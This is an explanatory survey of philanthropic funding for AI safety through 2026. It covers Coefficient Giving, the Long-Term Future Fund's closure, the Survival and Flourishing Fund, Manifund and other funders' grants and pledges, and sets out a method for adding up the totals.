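# Philanthropic funding for AI safety: Longview, Founders Pledge, the Future of Life Institute endowment and the wider set of funders

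## Where the money for AI safety work comes from

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. Private donors pay for much of this effort, including technical research, governance (work on laws and standards), advocacy and training. A small number of very rich people supply most of the money, usually through foundations, pooled funds and advisers rather than directly to the people who do the work. Longview Philanthropy advises large donors, and Founders Pledge collects promises from entrepreneurs to give part of what they earn when they sell their companies. Some of the money is held in endowments, which are invested to pay for work over many years. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US charity, has an endowment that came from a cryptocurrency gift in 2021.

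Most of the money pays for people's time. The Long-Term Future Fund, for nine years the best-known source of small grants in the field, published unusually detailed accounts of its spending. One of these, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), describes a $40,000 stipend for a researcher to work for six months on tools for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Another grantee received $1,500 to rent graphics processors for the experiments in a single paper. Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI risk, received $121,575, of which $71,000 was his own pay for the year and most of the rest went to contractors. Larger funders support the same kinds of work with larger grants. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, has a three-year grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder,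 according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey of funders and their grants.

Companies and governments also fund AI safety work. AI developers employ their own safety researchers, and in October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute runs a pooled research fund of more than £27 million, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among its backers. Two US agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offer awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work, but only to universities. Company money is awkward for work meant to restrain companies, and Manifund notes that the Astralis Foundation, which funds AI governance in Europe and Asia, refuses it. Philanthropy is therefore often the only realistic source of money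 for independent researchers, new organisations and advocates.

### From donor to grantee

Elon Musk's 2015 gift reached researchers by a fairly ordinary route, through a charity that distributed it as grants. In January of that year, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) announced that Musk would give the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI is a public charity, which in US law roughly means a charity with broad support or a public function. A private foundation, by contrast, is usually funded by one person, family or company and gives most of its money away as grants. FLI invited proposals from outside researchers, and its *$11M AI safety research program launched* reported that nearly 300 had applied and 37 teams had won a total of about $7 million, part of it from Open Philanthropy. One recipient, a small research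 project called AI Impacts, received $49,310, which together with $8,700 from an Oxford institute paid for one part-time researcher until September 2016. The largest sums went to established centres, and the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reported a £1 million grant to institutes at the two universities.

Donors with less money than Musk, or less certainty about where to send it, can use a donor-advised fund or a pooled fund. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gives irrevocably, takes the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later, sometimes years later. A pooled fund combines many donors' money, and its managers decide the grants. When the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes giving based on evidence and argument, set up its pooled funds in 2017, EA Funds expected them to draw donors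 away from an existing donor-advised fund, because the new funds were easier to use and had no large minimum gift.

The main argument for pooling donations is that finding and checking grants takes a lot of work. Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, argues that people giving alone tend to find organisations that already have publicists and networks, which need extra money least, and must do nearly all the work of checking each grant themselves. He concedes that a well-connected donor who knows the field may do better than a fund.

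Philanthropic advisers investigate and recommend grants, but the donor makes the final decision. A regrantor has more freedom, because the donor hands over a budget for the regrantor to spend on their own judgement. By Manifund's count, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has financed for most of its existence, has around 40 regrantors, each with roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give.

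Gifts often pass through several of these vehicles. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pays stipends to researchers, estimated in 2023 that about 40% of its money had historically come from Open Philanthropy.

### Promised money and paid money

Funders announce money at different stages, and each stage has its own term. A pledge is a promise to give in future, often made before anyone has chosen the recipients. Jan Beckers, a German investor, pledged €50 million in September 2026 over "three to seven years", which could mean anywhere from about €7 million to €17 million a year. Money is committed once a funder has promised it to a particular purpose or recipient. It is recommended once an evaluator or adviser has proposed a specific grant, and granted once the funder has approved that grant, normally with a signed agreement. The recipient can spend the money only once it is paid out.

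The gaps between these stages can be very large. By late September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes. It had approved agreements worth more than $750 million and disbursed nearly $200 million, about a quarter of the amount announced. These figures come from a report by the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, relayed by Manifund. The gap was smaller at the Long-Term Future Fund, where managers recommended $6.29 million and paid out $5.36 million over the eleven months to March 2024, Zhang and colleagues report.

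A funder can also withdraw a recommendation after publishing it. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund did so days after the announcement, because of the applicant's public statements.

### What a gift changes

Suppose a research group needs $100,000 to operate for another year. A large donor has privately decided to cover it in the autumn if nobody else does. In the spring, a smaller donor gives the group $100,000, so the large donor keeps its money. The group ends up with the same amount it would have had without the smaller donor's gift.

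The counterfactual effect of a gift is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Here the gift has no effect on the research group, so the smaller donor's contribution is whatever the large donor does with the $100,000 it didn't have to spend. If that money goes to the next project on the list, the smaller donor has in effect paid for that project, possibly without having heard of it. If it goes to malaria nets or stays invested, AI safety work gains nothing this year.

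In 2015, Open Philanthropy considered adding money to the Future of Life Institute's Musk-funded research grant round. Musk's contribution was capped at $6 million, and good proposals seemed likely to exceed that. Open Philanthropy decided that the cap was unlikely to rise even if the applications turned out well, and in May it told the institute that it planned to recommend at least $1 million. Its staff sat in on the review panel's meeting in late June, looked hardest at the proposals whose funding depended on the extra money, and settled on $1,186,000.

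Open Philanthropy's money also eased a restriction on Musk's share, which had to go out evenly at $2 million a year for three years. Any shorter project would leave part of a later year's allowance unspent, so the round could hardly use its whole budget unless every project ran for three years. Open Philanthropy's money paid for the shorter projects, and its staff persuaded some applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

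Open Philanthropy judged it "very unlikely" that this grant round would otherwise have paid for the extra projects, but fairly likely that some of them would have found money elsewhere. Only the second judgment matters for estimating how much additional research took place. Open Philanthropy funded the projects anyway, partly because it wanted the round as a whole to succeed so that good academics would not be discouraged from working in the field. Any donor in this position who announces early that it will fill a gap also removes the other donor's reason to fill it.

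Small donors face the same problem. The first managers of the pooled funds launched in 2017 all worked for Open Philanthropy or for GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017) acknowledged that, at worst, a donation might simply add to what Open Philanthropy was already spending, though it called even that a great outcome. It also argued that these managers would know better than anyone which gaps Open Philanthropy would leave, but acknowledged that choosing them narrowed the range of opinion.

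The solution is simpler when the funder knows what others have done. While the Long-Term Future Fund was considering a year's stipend for a biosecurity researcher, the applicant found other funding for most of the period, so the fund paid only the remaining $17,000.

### From 2015 to 2026

Open Philanthropy named AI risk a priority in March 2015, only a few months before it added money to Musk's round. It described that round as the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on the subject. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Over the following decade, the organization became by far the largest funder in the field. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, by which time its *Navigating Transformative AI* listed more than 570 grants.

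For most of 2022, it looked as though there would be a second funder on a similar scale. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund that February. Its two main experiments in giving away large sums quickly were a regranting programme and an open call for applications (FTX Future Fund, 2022). FTX collapsed in November. The fund's team resigned the day before the company filed for bankruptcy, writing in an open letter that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor", according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). Some grantees never received the money they had been promised. Others had been paid and tried to return the money before a court could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters investigation (ABI, 2023).

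The shortage affected people who had never dealt with FTX. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022 because less money was available to the field, and raised it again in 2023 when its own cash ran short. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an acceptance rate of 50% for the sixteen months to April 2023, excluding applications rejected at first sight. Over the next eleven months the rate was 23.7%. The mix of applicants may also have changed, so the shortage may not explain the whole fall.

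Every funder for which Manifund has figures for both years expects to give more in 2026 than in 2025, and several expect to more than double their giving, though many of these figures are targets or estimates. Behind these funders is wealth created by AI, including that of employees at AI companies. Lundin cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that this wealth could add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to what American philanthropists intend to give across all causes. This is a forecast, and donors may not give all they intend to.

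### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund operated throughout this period, and its record is a useful baseline for judging the larger sums elsewhere. It began in 2017 as one of the Centre for Effective Altruism's four pooled funds, managed by Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy. That March it granted $14,838 to a new non-profit that offered administrative help to researchers and had asked for $50,000 (EA Funds, *March 2017*, 2017). A group of part-time managers later took over the fund, most of whom also did research or ran organisations in the field.

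| Period | Paid out | Grants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to April 2023 (16 months) | $12.16 million | 327 | Bergal and colleagues |
| May 2023 to March 2024 (11 months) | $5.36 million | 141 | Zhang and colleagues |
| 2025 (12 months) | $1.16 million | 20 | Manifund |

Manifund puts the fund's giving at around $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024. That fits the middle row but understates 2022, when the fund was paying out at a rate of about $9 million a year. It must also overstate the early years, because Lundin gives a lifetime total of just under $35 million across more than 820 grants. The drop in 2025 seems to be real. The public database is missing more than 100 of the fund's grants, but its 2025 total matches, to the dollar, a separate payout chart kept by EA Funds, the division of the Centre that ran the fund. It is less clear why giving fell so far, because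 the last narrative report ends in March 2024.

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed it in August 2026. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave his reasons in its *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), but warned that his colleagues might not share all of them. When the fund started, people had few other places to apply, but several funders now run large programmes for the same kinds of people. The managers also had other work that they thought was more valuable than direct grantmaking. One of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons, a shared grant round for several funders.

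Another reason was legal. The grants that most excited Parikh often went to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to policy, which took a disproportionate amount of time and exposed the Centre to risk. He found himself adjusting which grants he would consider to suit what the Centre could comfortably administer. He says this was a reasonable trade-off for the Centre, but he no longer wanted to make it.

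Many people in the field say that it lacks staff to evaluate grant applications. Parikh thinks the ability to notice an important idea before it is popular and act on it is scarcer. He doubts that full-time grantmakers develop that ability, because they spend too little time building organisations or doing technical work.

EA Funds launched the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, on 11 August 2026 on nearly the opposite assumption. Lowe Lundin heads it full-time, and he points to the Centre's animal welfare fund, which grew quickly after it hired a full-time leader. He and Parikh are partly talking about different jobs, since Parikh agrees that small grants need dedicated staff to process them. Parikh also advises the new fund. But if Parikh is right about judgement, a full-time team will answer applicants faster without choosing much better grants.

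The new fund typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, mostly for technical safety and governance, and takes applications at any time. Lundin argues that the field has many courses and fellowships for individuals but too few organisations to employ them afterwards. Whether somebody tries to start one can depend on a first grant of $25,000, and many large funders do not make grants that small. He expects most of the grants to achieve little and a few to achieve enough to justify the rest.

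The old fund's managers did not pass on its name, reasoning that its reputation reflected the judgement of particular people. Of the roughly $3.7 million remaining, they sent about $2.8 million to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to the Transformative AI Fund as a seed grant. Giving What We Can, which assesses funds for donors, also treated the two funds separately. It had relied on the old fund in its recommendations, but in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* it declined to apply its assessment of that fund to a new team with a different scope. As of 1 November 2026, none of the new fund's grants had appeared in the public database.

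## The main funders and what each one gives

The Long-Term Future Fund paid out $1.16 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving listed about 350 times as much that year. Coefficient's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Good Ventures has no staff. Coefficient's staff of 217 finds and investigates the grants, though Tuna chairs Coefficient's board and Moskovitz also sits on it.

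Some donors let several groups decide how to spend their money. In 2026 Moskovitz put $29 million into grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators had recommended, and he joined the first round of Lightcone Commons, which has its own evaluators. Jaan Tallinn funds grants through both, and he has also contributed to a research fund run by an AI industry body. An applicant whom Coefficient turns down can therefore still receive Moskovitz's money if other evaluators like the proposal. This overlap is a problem for an organisation that wants independent backers, because two of its funders may be spending the same donor's money.

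These fortunes may also rise and fall together. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth is heavily exposed to AI. He wrote most of the post in October 2026, but Anthropic had gone public by the time he published it in late November, so the shares its employees may give away now have a market price.

### The figures

Manifund compiled most of the figures below, as of 1 November 2026, from funders' websites, job advertisements and private conversations. "Published" marks an amount that the funder or its staff stated, or the total of its own grant list. "Target" marks the funder's own plan or forecast, and "estimate" marks a figure from Manifund or another outsider.

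| Funder | Whose money | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Focus | Open to applications? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna | $409M (published) | Over $1bn (target) | Technical research, security, governance, training | Some programmes |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | None (estimate) | $250M (estimate) | Biological and cyber resilience, model safety, effects on young people | No |
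| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | Over $60M (published) | $200M (target, since withdrawn from its website) | Risks from frontier AI | No open call |
| Macroscopic | Manifund names no donor | $30M (estimate) | Up to $100M, all causes (target) | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems | By email, but it answers few proposals |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | No annual figure | About $100M "mobilized" (target) | Governance and safety in Europe and Asia | No |
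| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $34M (published) | $63M in its main round (published) | Existential risk from AI | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | Not yet running | $45M (target) | Broad | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | $15M (estimate) | $40M (estimate) | Urgent gaps | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | Over $10M (published) | $20M (estimate) | Academic research | No open call |
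| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving and others | Under $10,000 (published) | $11M (estimate) | Career changes and first projects | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers | No annual figure | $10M (estimate) | Individuals and young organisations | Yes |
| Manifund | Many donors | $5.9M (published) | $8M (estimate) | Public proposals of any kind | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | Endowment from a 2021 gift | $7.1M (published) | No figure | Research centres, media | Media creators only |
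| Transformative AI Fund | Seed grant and new donors | $1.2M, paid by its predecessor (published) | $4M (estimate) | Early-stage projects | Yes |
| AI Safety Fund (Frontier Model Forum) | AI companies and philanthropies | Over $5M (published) | No grants announced | Testing of advanced models | No open call |

The figures for 2026 are much less reliable than those for 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its main round to distribute $14 million to $28 million, but it recommended more than twice the upper figure. Planned grants also don't always happen. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign of the money, and the announcement is no longer on the Navigation Fund's website. Some money appears in two rows because Coefficient pays for part of BlueDot's work and the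 Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund.

### Coefficient Giving

The $409 million for 2025 combines 189 grants worth $324.3 million on the Navigating Transformative AI Fund's public list with 43 worth $85.0 million on the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund's. The Opportunities Fund also pays for general work on catastrophic risks, such as careers advice and university courses, so some of its $85 million is only loosely connected to AI. Coefficient revises both lists. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the Opportunities Fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because Coefficient had re-dated or reclassified some grants.

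Coefficient's own totals are hard to match to these lists. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $351 million in commitments for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. (Fieldbuilding means training people and setting up the groups, events and institutions that a research field needs.) Because $351 million is more than the whole AI list contains, Manifund concludes that the list is incomplete, but Coefficient may record some of its fieldbuilding grants under the Opportunities Fund. The number of grants is better evidence that the list is incomplete. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports more than 200 grants, totaling $157 million, for technical AI safety alone, but the AI list has only 189 grants of every kind for that year.

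People usually quote a figure of $1 billion for 2026, but it has referred to different things at different times. Manifund records it as an allocation to catastrophic risks, which include biosecurity as well as AI. In May, a member of Coefficient's AI staff wrote in a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that they expected about $1 billion for AI grants from Good Ventures alone, and more from other donors Coefficient advises. By September, Coefficient was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. It counted biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far that year.

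In March, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026 because some teams would spend their time creating organisations that could absorb more money in later years. But in August, Coefficient committed $352 million to its AI portfolio, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Many of these commitments cover several years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, has $68 million for three years. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to deceive their developers, has more than $70 million for two years. Grantees are therefore likely to receive much less in 2026 than Coefficient commits.

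Some of the largest grants are missing from the public AI list. As of 1 November 2026, it did not include the Redwood grant, the $10 million for a new institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, or the $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The Resolution grant is Coefficient's largest ever for AI safety. The missing grants add up to about $240 million, almost exactly as much as the list's 75 grants for 2026 combined. Coefficient often adds grants to its lists months after making them, so these may still appear. Its August commitments alone are larger than the $287 million that both lists together show so far for the year.

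Coefficient's money goes mainly to organisations, some of which were tiny when it first supported them. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, received $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project run by people connected with a Stanford student initiative. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now trains around 100 people at a time. More recent grantees have grown faster. Kairos, which started in mid-2024 and supports university AI safety groups, has raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years of work. Academics receive smaller sums. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports that two professors at Waterloo and Carleton in Canada won $412,500 over two years.

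Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees through its own research, but people who want to start an organisation can approach it. *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for founders that opened in September and has no deadline, offers $200,000 to $2 million for the earliest stage, up to $20 million for the next, and from $20 million to more than $200 million for an organisation ready to expand. Separate calls cover training programmes, events, groups, shared offices and media, and Coefficient aims to decide on those applications within three months. On 4 September, BlueDot took over Coefficient's programme for individuals who want to change careers.

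Besides making grants, Coefficient Giving invests in companies whose products might reduce risks from AI or biological threats. In October 2026 it announced that it would immediately donate any shares it received from these investments to the Against Malaria Foundation. Coefficient wants to make its AI policy grants without any financial interest in the companies that policy would affect. It expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027, according to an Against Malaria Foundation page cited by Manifund.

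Good Ventures remains the main source of the money Coefficient directs, but other donors supplied more than $200 million of it in 2025, over twice the previous year's amount. That total covers all causes, and Coefficient gives no separate figure for AI. It is recruiting more donors who can give at least $250,000 a year, and in September it hired Joe Huston to lead its work with them.

### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

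The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began in 2019, calls itself a "virtual fund", meaning it organises grant rounds but holds no large pool of money. A related company with ten staff runs the rounds, and part-time evaluators (twelve in 2026) recommend where the money should go.

The fund's growth in 2026 came almost entirely from Moskovitz. The fund recommended $34.3 million across 88 grants in 2025 and $63.1 million across 115 grants in the main round of 2026. Tallinn is paying $34.1 million of the 2026 total, about as much as the fund recommended the year before, and Moskovitz is paying the other $29.0 million. The published 2026 total fell by about $1.4 million in the two weeks after the announcement, and the fund warns that it may change again.

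Most of the grants aim to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster, and nearly all go to organisations. Tallinn is unusually explicit about wanting to restrict AI. His priorities include speed limits, off-switches, liability laws and certification of data centres, along with constructive work such as safety specifications and controls built into hardware. He has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for AI companies that let competitors' staff help inspect their models before release, under independent supervision. The prize could reach $20 million if other funders join.

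Organisations can apply to the fund all year for a Speculation Grant, a faster award that any one of about 40 people can approve from their own budget. The same application puts them in line for the next main round, which they can't apply to directly. More than 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had already received a Speculation Grant, so in practice an unknown organisation needs to convince one of those 40 people first.

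The fund also ran smaller rounds in 2026, worth $2 million to $4 million each, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. It expected to publish the results in November. The table leaves out these rounds because they are mostly outside AI safety.

Lightcone Commons copies much of this process and draws on the same two donors. Its founder, Oliver Habryka, began with tentative promises totalling about $24 million, including about $5 million from Moskovitz and $10 million from Tallinn on condition that others gave as much. By November 2026 Lightcone Commons expected to distribute around $45 million in its first round. It has not published who supplied the additional $20 million or so, or whether the early promises changed. It had not published a list of grantees by 1 November, though one grantee, the prediction platform Manifold Markets, had announced a grant of $275,000.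 Individuals and organisations can apply, and anyone who missed the first round goes into the second, which is due to close in mid-December.

### Funders that find their own grantees

Macroscopic, Astralis and the Tactical Opportunities Fund all expect to give or raise tens of millions of dollars in 2026, but an outsider has little chance of getting money by writing to them. Their figures are also among the hardest to check.

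Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit that Ruairí Donnelly, Jonas Vollmer, David Althaus and Daniel Kestenholz founded in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research. It later became Polaris Ventures and then Macroscopic. Within AI it works on misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems, and AI welfare (whether AI systems could be harmed and what people would owe them if so). It also supports animal welfare and what it calls reason and democracy, and invests in companies. On its grants page, it promises "up to $100m in total" this year across all these areas. Manifund lists the full $100 million in its table of AI safety funding, but this can only be an upper limit because the total also covers the other areas. The $30 million figure for 2025 comes from a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, so it has weaker support than most of the other figures for that year. Macroscopic makes grants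 of $100,000 to $15 million, which suit organisations better than individuals. Anyone can email a proposal, but it does not answer most of them.

Astralis, a British non-profit with a Swedish sister foundation, combines money from more than a dozen donors in several countries and says none of them dominates. It refuses money from AI companies and their employees, and from governments and political parties active in AI policy. Most of its money goes through a pooled fund called Shared Horizons to organisations working on AI governance and safety in Europe and Asia, including China. Its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the EU team of the Institute for Law & AI.

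Astralis publishes no totals on its website. Manifund took its figures from an August 2026 job advertisement, which listed more than $60 million "mobilized" so far that year and a goal of about $100 million by the end of the year. Manifund's table counts that goal as money Astralis will donate in 2026, but "mobilized" could mean raised rather than granted. The advertisement also lists a goal of $100 million in grants for 2027, and Astralis had raised and spent only a little over $30 million in its first 18 months. Much of the 2026 money may therefore reach grantees a year later than the table implies.

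JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023 to fund opportunities that would close before slower funders could act. Several donors supply the money, and the fund's staff amounts to roughly one full-time position. The fund says it has raised more than $30 million and made more than 150 grants. Manifund's figure of $15 million for 2025 is largely a guess, because only $1.75 million of grants passed through the fund's public account that year. Its figure of $40 million for 2026 comes from private communications, and Trace, Manifund's grants database, lists only $25 million for that year. The fund has no application form, so Manifund suggests that projects post a public proposal on its platform in the hope that Zhang sees it.

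### Money for academics

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is the funder most clearly designed for universities. Most of its AI funding supports beneficial uses of AI or faster progress in the technology, and a small part goes to safety research. In 2025 it announced more than $10 million for 27 safety projects. In early 2026 it added 21 projects on the safety of models that do extra computation while answering, but it has published neither their total cost nor its budget for the year. Manifund's estimate of $20 million for 2026 therefore has little published evidence to support it.

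In 2026 Schmidt Sciences ran calls for proposals on trustworthy AI, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on the safety of many AI systems acting together. All of them closed by August. It ran the call on multiple AI systems with Google DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA and others, and together they offered up to $10 million in awards of up to $1 million each. As of 1 November Schmidt Sciences had named no winners from any of the calls, although it had promised decisions on trustworthy AI and interpretability by the summer. Michael Belinsky, who led the safety programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, and Schmidt Sciences has not named a successor.

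The AI Safety Fund, the other funder with a large share of academic grantees, has nearly finished giving. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set it up in October 2023 with money from those companies, Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations. The fund's most recent grants, in December 2025, totalled a little over $5 million. The fund received more than 100 proposals, and the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists eleven winners, including Caltech, Morgan State University and the universities of Illinois and Toronto. The rest are non-profits and private companies. The projects include testing whether AI agents could carry out cyberattacks and developing software that detects designs for dangerous proteins.

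The fund has announced no grantees since. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent problems. Manifund takes this to mean that the fund is winding down. That seems right, since the fund's two rounds have used most of its total of just over $10 million, but the Forum has not announced that it will close the fund. The Forum has had to run the fund itself since June 2025, when the Meridian Institute, the non-profit that administered it, announced that it was shutting down.

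### Money for individuals and new organisations

BlueDot Impact has quickly become the main source of very small grants. It began in 2022 as a training organisation and gave away less than $10,000 in 2025. By 1 November 2026, it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, almost all of them that year. Most were Rapid Grants, which average about $3,000 and pay for small projects, events or travel. The application takes around 15 minutes, and BlueDot replies in five days on average. Most of the money, however, went to 95 people who were leaving other work for AI safety or biosecurity. They received an average of about $59,000 each and could have asked for up to $200,000.

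BlueDot also offers Seed Grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people starting a project or organisation. It publishes no total for these, so Manifund's estimate of $11 million for the year excludes them. That estimate includes some biosecurity work. As of November, BlueDot's suggested projects for Seed Grants were all about biosecurity, though it said AI safety ones would follow. BlueDot has raised $71 million, of which the largest part on public record is $25.6 million from Coefficient. Most of that money pays for BlueDot's courses and staff as well as its grants.

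Jan Beckers has pledged €50 million over three to seven years through the GTR AI Safety Fund. Beckers, who founded the investment firm BIT Capital, set up the Berlin foundation behind the fund in 2023 with his sister Lisa, who runs it. The fund chooses people first and does not assign them projects. It accepts applicants from any country and at any career stage, and asks for a CV and a proposal of one to three pages. It aims to reply within 21 days with either a decision or an invitation to talk. Earlier grantees include Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative. The fund publishes neither its grant sizes nor an annual budget, so it is not yet clear how many people it can support.

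Unlike these funders, Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, has applicants publish their proposals and lets anyone contribute. It moved $5.9 million to 144 projects in 2025 and $7.05 million to about 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026. Grants range up to $500,000 and can arrive within days. Some of the money comes from regrantors and some from special funds such as the $500,000 Falcon Fund, which mostly makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000. A public proposal can attract donors the applicant has never heard of, but having to publish plans rules out some security and policy work. Competition can be severe, as it was at a related experiment called grantmaking.ai, which received 581 applications and gave $1 million to 33 projects in the summer of 2026.

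EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund serves similar applicants and rarely gives more than $300,000. Founders who need more can try Halcyon Futures, which offers up to $3 million to start a non-profit and takes applications only by email. Coefficient is the main option for amounts above $3 million.

### Established institutes

Established research institutes can approach nearly all the large funders, and many would rather not depend on just one. Tsimerman founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in September 2026 with Andrew Critch, a board member of the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds. The institute is hiring dozens of theorists, and its first research term begins in January. It is already looking for more funders. According to Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, Coefficient supplied the first $10 million and the institute still needs more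 donors.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that does technical safety research, seems to have diversified its funding better than most, though its funders overlap. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names its main supporters in 2025 as Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn both contributed to the AI Safety Fund, and Coefficient funds the Georgetown centre. Coefficient also probably supplied most of FAR.AI's $30 million, because Schmidt Sciences spread a little over $10 million across 27 safety projects that year, and the AI Safety Fund a little over $5 million across eleven.

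## How to survey the funding and add it up

The amounts in Manifund's table for 2025 sum to about $566 million, and Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of that. Some rows count grants that a funder approved, some count grants that evaluators recommended, and some count gifts that an adviser says it influenced. A few reasonable changes to what counts can move the total by $100 million.

Other people can check and repeat a survey if its compiler follows a fixed set of steps and writes down each choice:

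1. Write a rule for which grants count as AI safety, and try it on difficult cases before collecting figures.
2. Choose the stage at which to count money, such as the approval of a grant, and decide how to treat grants that cover several years.
3. List the sources for each funder and record where every figure came from.
4. Remove money that appears twice.
5. List the funders and grants that have no figure, rather than entering them as zero.
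6. Date the result and save copies of the pages, because funders revise and delete them.

### Deciding what counts as AI safety

A workable rule is to count a grant if its main purpose is to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. The rule has to apply to individual grants rather than whole foundations, because large foundations usually fund many kinds of work.

Humanity AI, a coalition of ten US foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Packard, is a good test of what to count as AI safety funding. In October 2025 it announced plans to spend $500 million over five years. Spread evenly, that is $100 million a year, more than any funder in Manifund's 2025 table except Coefficient. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five areas for the money: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy,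 and security. The examples given for security are driverless cars and automated decisions about credit, although the name sounds close to AI safety.

The coalition's members make most of their grants separately, but the first awards from their pooled fund give a better idea of their priorities. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes about $8 million of awards. The largest, $3 million, pays for community discussions in public libraries about how AI should be used. Others support journalism, art and guidance for colleges. The Council on Foreign Relations, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Partnership on AI each received $500,000 for work that might reasonably count as AI governance. Counting all three in full adds $1.5 million. In September, Humanity AI (2026) announced an open call for a further $10 million, but only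 for projects on education, work and culture.

Leaving out all ten foundations would also be a mistake. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records two grants, worth $450,000 in total, for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists to work on reducing risks from AI. Both grants clearly count as AI safety funding, but Packard filed one under "Special Initiatives" and the other under democracy, rights and governance, so a search for a programme called AI safety would miss them.

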